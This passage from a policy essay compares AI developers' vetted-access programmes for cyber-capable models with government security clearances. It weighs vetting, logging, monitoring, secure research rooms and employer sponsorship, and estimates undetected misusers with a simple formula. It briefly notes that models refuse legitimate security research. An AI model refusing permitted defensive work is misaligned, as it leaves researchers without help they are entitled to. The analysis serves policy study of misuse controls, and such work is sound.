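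GPT-6 Sol might refuse her anyway because of its training. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* suggests that businesses test their access by asking for a proof of concept for a known flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. In its example of a refusal, the model won't package an exploit but offers a "defensive verifier" instead. If the researcher got a similar answer, she might be able to check whether a router has a flaw, but she couldn't show the manufacturer what an attacker could do with it.

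Both programmes place tighter limits on paid work for clients. Anthropic treats it as external use and requires a separate approval for each service. OpenAI's guide for businesses excludes security services sold to outsiders.

### Do the companies check that she has permission?

Both companies tell users to test only what they own or have authority to test. Neither lists proof of permission to test a particular product among its published requirements for individuals, so both seem to rely on the applicant's word. Anthropic is stricter with organisations' own red teams, which must confirm that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance.

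This leaves a gap that monitoring can only partly close, because the prompts might look exactly the same if the researcher ran her program against a neighbour's router. OpenAI acknowledges in *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, the Japanese version of its application page, that it doesn't expect identity and use-case checks to prevent all misuse.

Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Automated systems flag suspicious activity, and people review the flags. Some organisations are exempt from retention, and Anthropic is preparing a system in which large customers keep the data themselves and, by default, do any human review.

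OpenAI handles data retention separately, and Daybreak approval doesn't exempt anyone from it. OpenAI's addendum for participants requires customers to pay for third parties' losses if they break the programme's terms, and removes the usual cap on their liability. A government agency is exempt from paying third parties' losses if the law prevents it from agreeing to do so. For a security firm, unlimited liability may be a stronger deterrent than losing its account.

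A user can also lose access without doing anything wrong. OpenAI removed some individuals from Blue after discovering an error in its verification process. It apologised and asked them to apply again, but did not promise to restore their access.

Applicants can do little if a check fails. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a support employee told a rejected applicant that the programme allowed no retries or appeals. OpenAI's current help page says that some people may get another attempt, but support staff still can't overturn a decision or explain it.

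### How many people have these programmes admitted?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how many people have joined Daybreak or the Cyber Verification Program, how many they turned away, or how many lost access for misuse. The nearest figure is for Project Glasswing, which had about 200 organisations after the June expansion. Anthropic says Red Team reviews are running past their two-week target because of high demand, but it doesn't give the number of applications.

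The published figures on refusals are also limited. At the June launch, Anthropic said Fable 5's safeguards were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Most sessions presumably had nothing to do with security, so a researcher who spends all day on exploits would have triggered the safeguards far more often. OpenAI's completion rates come from a set of test prompts, so they don't show how often approved researchers are refused in their work.

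Without admission figures, it is hard for outsiders to judge whether the companies choose fairly, or whether Anthropic, for example, rejects most independent researchers while approving most large firms. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued that selective access gives the companies a new kind of power, because they help decide which defenders can use the strongest tools.

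## Which parts of the classified arrangement could serve civilian users?

Logging, an accountable employer and a separate model version would serve civilian users best, and private developers already use all three in some form. A developer could copy the background investigation, the continuing checks and the closed network only in part or at considerable cost, and it can't create criminal penalties.

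Each of these parts reduces a different risk, so a developer can adopt only the ones that suit the people and tasks it wants to allow.

### Investigating people, then checking them again

A background investigation reduces the risk of admitting someone with a history of crime, deception or hostile foreign ties. A developer can't order a government investigation of its customers, but the government's prices indicate what one costs. In fiscal year 2026, a Top Secret investigation cost $5,890 and a Secret one $455, according to *What a Cleared Hire Really Costs*, a post on the blog of the job site ClearedJobs.Net. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency kept its rates for new investigations the same for 2027. At those prices, investigating 10,000 civilian researchers to the Top Secret standard would cost about $59 million, and investigating them to the Secret standard would cost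 about $4.6 million.

The delay in vetting may be a bigger obstacle than the price. Top Secret investigations took 57 days on average in early 2026, but the whole vetting process took 205 days for high-risk cases in the previous quarter. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy memo by Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, cites estimates that Chinese models are three to seven months behind American ones. A researcher who applied on the day a model came out might be approved at about the time foreign attackers got a comparable model.

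A developer could instead commission a commercial background check, which could cover court records, past jobs and references, but not intelligence files. It would reveal little about applicants from countries with poor public records.

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) proposes checks of this kind for AI companies' own staff, with more scrutiny for more sensitive access. Most employees would need only a check of immigration status and government watch lists. The few who could disable a model's safeguards might face a detailed questionnaire and continuing checks, modelled on those for security clearances. For customers, the same principle would mean a light check for someone who analyses malware and a heavier one for someone who wants working exploits for power stations.

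California law makes discreet checks on staff difficult. An employer that pays an outside firm to investigate someone must get written permission and let that person request the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive findings and send the company only a recommendation. The person might then never learn the reason for a negative recommendation or have a chance to correct a mistake.

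Continuing checks address the risk that a trustworthy person changes after approval. DCSA's *Billing Rates & Resources* lists a monthly charge to agencies of $7.65 per person for automated record checks and for following up on alerts. At that rate, covering 10,000 people would cost about $918,000 a year. A private developer could repeat its identity checks and, if users agreed, monitor public court records. It would miss anything that appears only in government files, and researchers would give up some privacy while they stayed in the programme.

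### An employer that answers for the user

An employer knows what its staff are supposed to be working on and can discipline them. This reduces the risk that someone uses a powerful model for a task outside their job.

A developer can reproduce this part with a contract, giving only organisations access to its riskiest tools and making them pay for any damage. OpenAI and Anthropic already do this to some extent. It costs the developer little because the employer does most of the work.

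*What Sponsoring a Clearance Actually Costs a Company*, another post on the ClearedJobs.Net blog, lists the costs to employers that sponsor clearances: the investigation, the wait, the continuing checks and the fixed overhead of being a cleared facility. A civilian programme could leave out the facility overhead and most of the wait, so smaller firms would be able to afford it.

The main drawback is that people who work alone would lose access. An employer also has a reason to hide misuse if reporting it would end the firm's access, and Jack Teixeira's case shows that colleagues may keep quiet even without a commercial motive.

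### A closed network, with logs

A closed network keeps the model and its output from leaving and stops an AI agent from attacking computers on the internet. A developer could get a similar effect by running the model in an isolated test lab that contains only the software being tested. This would be much less convenient for researchers, who couldn't look up documentation, download the latest version of a product or send a report to its manufacturer. They also couldn't test a live website, even with the owner's permission.

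Logging is easier for a civilian developer than for the supplier of a classified network, because the model usually runs on the developer's own servers. Just Security recommends that AI companies log both what employees ask a model and what it answers. When a model can generate sensitive information on demand, a list of the files that employees or customers opened isn't enough.

Reviewing the logs requires staff. If 10,000 researchers each sent 50 prompts a day and an automated system flagged one prompt in 1,000, there would be 500 flags to review each day. At five minutes per flag, that would keep about six reviewers busy, which a large AI company could easily afford.

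The researchers would lose confidentiality. Their logs would contain details of unrepaired flaws, which anyone who stole the logs could use in attacks. A security firm might also have promised its clients that no outsider would see its findings.

### Criminal penalties and separate models

Someone who leaks classified information or lies on the clearance questionnaire can go to prison, and that threat deters people whom a background investigation would miss. A developer can only close a civilian user's account and sue.

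Civilians who break into computers already risk prison under hacking laws. In the classified system, people can also be punished before anyone attacks a computer, for acts such as lying to get access or passing on what they learned. Congress could create similar offences for a civilian programme, but honest researchers might then stay away for fear of being prosecuted for a mistake. American law would also do little to deter users in countries that don't extradite.

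Giving vetted users a separate version of a model lets them get dangerous help while reducing the risk that the public can get it too. Developers can train the versions differently, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6-Cyber, or put different filters around the same model, as Anthropic does for Mythos and Fable. A separately trained model costs more because the developer has to test it again after every change, and anyone who steals it gets a model already trained not to refuse. Filters are cheaper to change, but someone who steals the model gets it without them.

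### How many misusers would get through?

A simple formula shows how vetting and monitoring combine:

Expected undetected misusers = N × p × (1 − d) × (1 − m)

N is the number of applicants, and p is the share who intend misuse now or will later. Vetting screens out a share d of those people, and monitoring catches a share m of the rest.

Only one number in the example below comes from an official count. The latest published total for clearances appears to be in the *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). According to ClearanceJobs' *How many people have a security clearance* (2021), that report counted 4.2 million people eligible for classified information, of whom 2.9 million had access. These people had already been cleared, so using 2.9 million as the number of applicants makes N a little too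 low.

| | Cleared workforce | Civilian programme |
|---|---|---|
| N, applicants | 2,900,000 (official count) | 10,000 (assumption) |
| p, share intending misuse (assumption) | 0.01% | 1% |
| People intending misuse | 290 | 100 |
| d, share of them that vetting screens out (assumption) | 60% | 40% |
| Misusers who get access | 116 | 60 |
| m, share of the rest that monitoring catches (assumption) | 10% | 60% |
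| Undetected misusers | About 104 | 24 |

The example uses a much higher p for the civilian programme because that programme would attract people who want exploits, including criminals, while most clearance applicants just want a job. The example uses a low m for the cleared workforce because agencies mostly watch for leaks, and it isn't clear that anyone reads Claude Gov's risk scores.

On these assumptions, about one cleared applicant in 28,000 becomes an undetected misuser, compared with about one civilian applicant in 420. The cleared workforce still includes more undetected misusers in total because it is much larger. But only some cleared people use a frontier model. If 100,000 did, the formula would give about four undetected misusers.

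Nearly all of the difference between the two rates comes from p, which nobody seems to have measured. The expected number of undetected misusers in the civilian programme is less than one if p is 0.01%, and 240 if p is 10%. OpenAI and Anthropic could narrow this range by publishing how many approved users they have caught misusing the models.

### When does monitoring matter more than vetting?

Monitoring alone leaves fewer misusers than vetting alone whenever m is higher than d. In the civilian programme, vetting alone would leave 60 misusers and monitoring alone would leave 40. In the cleared workforce, the figures would be 116 and 261.

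Better monitoring could also make a large difference on classified networks. If agencies raised the share of misusers that monitoring detects (m) from 10% to 60%, the number of undetected misusers would fall from about 104 to 46. To get the same result from vetting alone, they would have to screen out 82% of would-be misusers instead of 60%.

Vetting can't detect an intention that someone forms only after getting access, but monitoring can still catch the misuse that follows. Suppose half of the 100 civilian misusers decide to misuse the model only after they get access. Even perfect vetting would miss those 50, while monitoring that caught 60% of all misusers would miss 40 without any vetting. Monitoring could also catch a thief who takes over an honest researcher's account.

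The formula treats vetting and monitoring as independent, but a person who can fool an investigator may also be good at disguising prompts. In that case m would be lower for misusers who got past vetting, and more of them would go undetected than the formula gives.

### Output that can leave

Someone who misuses a model can do more harm if she can take its output away. An exploit, for example, is a file that she can copy, sell and use long after the developer has closed her account. On a closed network, she would first have to smuggle the file out.

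This also changes the value of monitoring. In the civilian example, monitoring catches 36 of the 60 misusers who get access. If it blocks their requests, only the other 24 get an exploit, but if a reviewer notices a day later, all 60 already have one. If each then passes it to five other people, another 300 could use it.

A civilian programme with downloadable output needs classifiers that check answers before users see them, as well as logs that people read later. It can rely more on logs when the output is less useful to an attacker. For example, a suggested repair is safer to release than a working exploit, though a skilled attacker can sometimes work out the flaw from the repair.

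### The case for using clearances as a template

Policy researchers call steering powerful cyber models towards defenders "differential access", a term from a 2025 report, according to Lawfare. Two supporters, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, want the government to negotiate access for federal agencies, contractors and operators of critical infrastructure, but they don't propose that every user hold a clearance. Their arguments still support using parts of the classified arrangement for civilian access.

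Security clearances could be useful for civilian access because the government has already vetted the people who hold them. A developer that accepted clearances could admit a cleared penetration tester at a defence contractor without investigating her again. But there is no public register of clearances, so her employer or the government would have to confirm hers. Most of the 2.9 million people with clearances also have jobs unrelated to finding software flaws, so the developer would still need to check her skills and why she wants access.

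Institutional responsibility is a better argument. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt point out that AI companies have a limited view of national security threats, while the government has classified intelligence and knows which systems its agencies depend on. It could tell a developer that a particular water company needs help urgently. That is a good reason to consult the government about priorities, but it doesn't require government approval of each researcher.

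Tailored models are also worth copying, because a model that refuses legitimate work doesn't help defenders much. But defenders need more than access to a suitable model. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that trusted access helps when defenders can also quickly decide which flaws matter and fix them. A hospital that can't interrupt its systems to install fixes gains little from finding more flaws.

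### Who would it leave out?

A clearance requirement would exclude nearly all foreign researchers and most independent ones. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that treating access as a national security matter pushes other countries towards their own models or freely available Chinese ones. It cites Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June as proof that allied users can lose a model overnight.

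Even allied governments can be denied access to new models. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, though the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

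Just Security notes that some American rules on weapons technology already let companies look at a foreign employee's conduct and contacts, such as regular travel to certain countries or business ties there, instead of relying on nationality alone. A developer could assess a Brazilian researcher in the same way. This wouldn't help everyone, because the same body of rules has a policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals. It also wouldn't protect foreign users from another order like the one in June.

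For independent researchers, the reply is that a developer can check their public record of reported flaws instead, which takes minutes.

### Does it give the state too much power?

Critics worry about how officials would use their authority over government clearances. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June, provides for a voluntary framework to assess models with advanced cyber abilities before release. The National Security Agency's director uses a classified test to decide which models the framework covers. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) objects that an intelligence agency would help decide who gets early access, with no required public summary and no role for the GAO, which investigates for Congress.

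Later reports suggest that she had reason to worry. In July, Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models. A White House official denied this, saying cooperation was voluntary and companies still decided when and how widely to release their models (Reporter.gr, *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek account of a CNBC story).

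Both claims could be accurate if companies feel unable to refuse a voluntary request. RUSI makes a similar point about "capture", by which it means a developer negotiating alone with the government has little power to resist. The D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic gives developers another reason to be cautious.

The rules for joining were still unclear in the autumn. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described uncertainty about a "trusted partner" programme for companies that want models before the public gets them. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) said the administration still hadn't published its framework on 13 October.

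Supporters can reply that some secrecy is necessary, since adversaries would learn from a published test what the government can detect. Hickok accepts that this is why the test is classified. But the government could still publish its rules for admitting people, and let rejected applicants appeal, without revealing anything about the test. RUSI notes that the European Union's AI Office already bases its own access to models on powers set out in a published law.

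### Would developers lose sight of how people use their models?

Anthropic can't see how the Defense Department uses Claude Gov. Copying that arrangement for civilians would remove monitoring, the best safeguard a private developer has. In the civilian example, having no monitoring (m = 0) would raise the number of undetected misusers from 24 to 60.

Developers can't see how their models are used on classified networks because of the network, not because users hold clearances. A developer could accept a clearance as evidence about a user and still run the model on its own servers, where it can read the logs.

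### Is restricting access a mistake in itself?

Some critics think any narrow programme wastes time that defenders can't get back. Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* argues for giving AI tools to as many defenders as possible, even if some attackers also get them. It points out that adversaries will eventually obtain similar models anyway, and that unauthorised people had reportedly already accessed restricted ones.

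Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt agree that restricted models are an attractive target, but conclude that the government should help secure them. They think restricting models is worthwhile only if defenders use the time this gives them. Mythos costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller models, so they also want cheaper models for organisations with many systems to protect.

Broad access makes sense for finding and repairing security flaws, because many people can do useful work and the output is less dangerous. Restrictions are easier to justify for writing complete exploits, because one person who misuses the model can supply many attackers.

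### A secure room

Researchers who study sensitive personal data already have a level of access between public access and a security clearance. The US Census Bureau and its partners run secure research centres, many of them at universities. A researcher passes a background check, swears to keep the data confidential and works on approved projects. Staff review her results before she can take them away. If she reveals confidential data, she can face up to five years in prison or a fine of up to $250,000.

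An AI developer could work with universities to set up similar rooms. Suppose the independent researcher with the router books a desk. She shows her ID and the manufacturer's bug bounty rules, then connects her router to a test network without internet access. The room's only outside link goes to the developer's servers, so the developer can monitor the model and doesn't have to install a copy that someone could steal. When she has a working exploit, staff send it directly to the manufacturer over an encrypted link, and she leaves with a written summary.

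Exploits would be harder to review than statistics. A census reviewer checks whether a table could identify a person, and can ask for changes if it could. Similar changes wouldn't work for an exploit, because removing the dangerous part also removes the proof that the manufacturer needs. The researcher could also memorize a short exploit and type it out at home.

The rooms would be expensive. Suppose each has eight desks, opens 250 days a year and costs $500,000 a year to run. A day at a desk would then cost $250. If 10,000 researchers each needed 20 days a year, the programme would need 100 rooms and cost $50 million a year. The rooms would also be impractical for people who live far away, unless foreign universities ran their own and American export rules allowed it.

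If the rooms raised m from 60% to 90%, the number of undetected misusers in the civilian example would fall from 24 to six. Those six would also find it harder to take anything useful away.

### Access through an employer

If the researcher had an accountable employer, she would work at her own desk. The employer would confirm who she is, assign her to a test and keep the owner's written permission. The developer would log her prompts and send serious alerts to a named person at her firm. The developer or the employer could suspend her access immediately, and the employer would pay for damage if it had failed to supervise her.

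Tying each user's access to a specific, authorised job would go further than today's organisation-only tiers. If a user had permission to test one router, a classifier given that information could block her requests about another. This would apply the classified system's need-to-know rule to tasks, without investigating users' foreign relatives or debts.

A researcher without an employer could ask a university or a bug bounty company to sponsor her. The sponsor would have to know her work well enough to accept some responsibility for it, and some institutions would refuse because of the liability. Still, a Brazilian university could sponsor a researcher who could never get an American clearance.

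If the firms' own checks raised d from 40% to 60% and their supervision raised m from 60% to 70%, the number of undetected misusers would fall from 24 to 12. But users could still take the output elsewhere, so each of those 12 could do more harm than a misuser in a secure room.

The table shows which parts each design borrows.

| Part of the classified arrangement | Could a private developer copy it? | Secure room | Accountable employer |
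|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation of the person | Partly, with commercial checks | A short background check | The employer's own check |
| Continuing checks | Partly, with public records | Identity and project checks at each visit | Supervision at work |
| Accountable employer | Yes, by contract | Not required | Yes, or a sponsor |
| Closed network | Yes, at high cost | Yes, with a link to the developer | No |
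| Logging | Yes, with a better view than on a classified network | Yes, and staff review what leaves | Yes, with alerts to the employer |
| Criminal penalties | No | Only if Congress passes a law | No, but the employer is liable for damage |
| Separate model version | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Employer access probably suits most penetration testing and exploit work because it is cheap and lets researchers use their normal tools. Secure rooms make more sense for the small amount of work whose output would be most dangerous if it leaked, such as exploits for the control systems of power stations.
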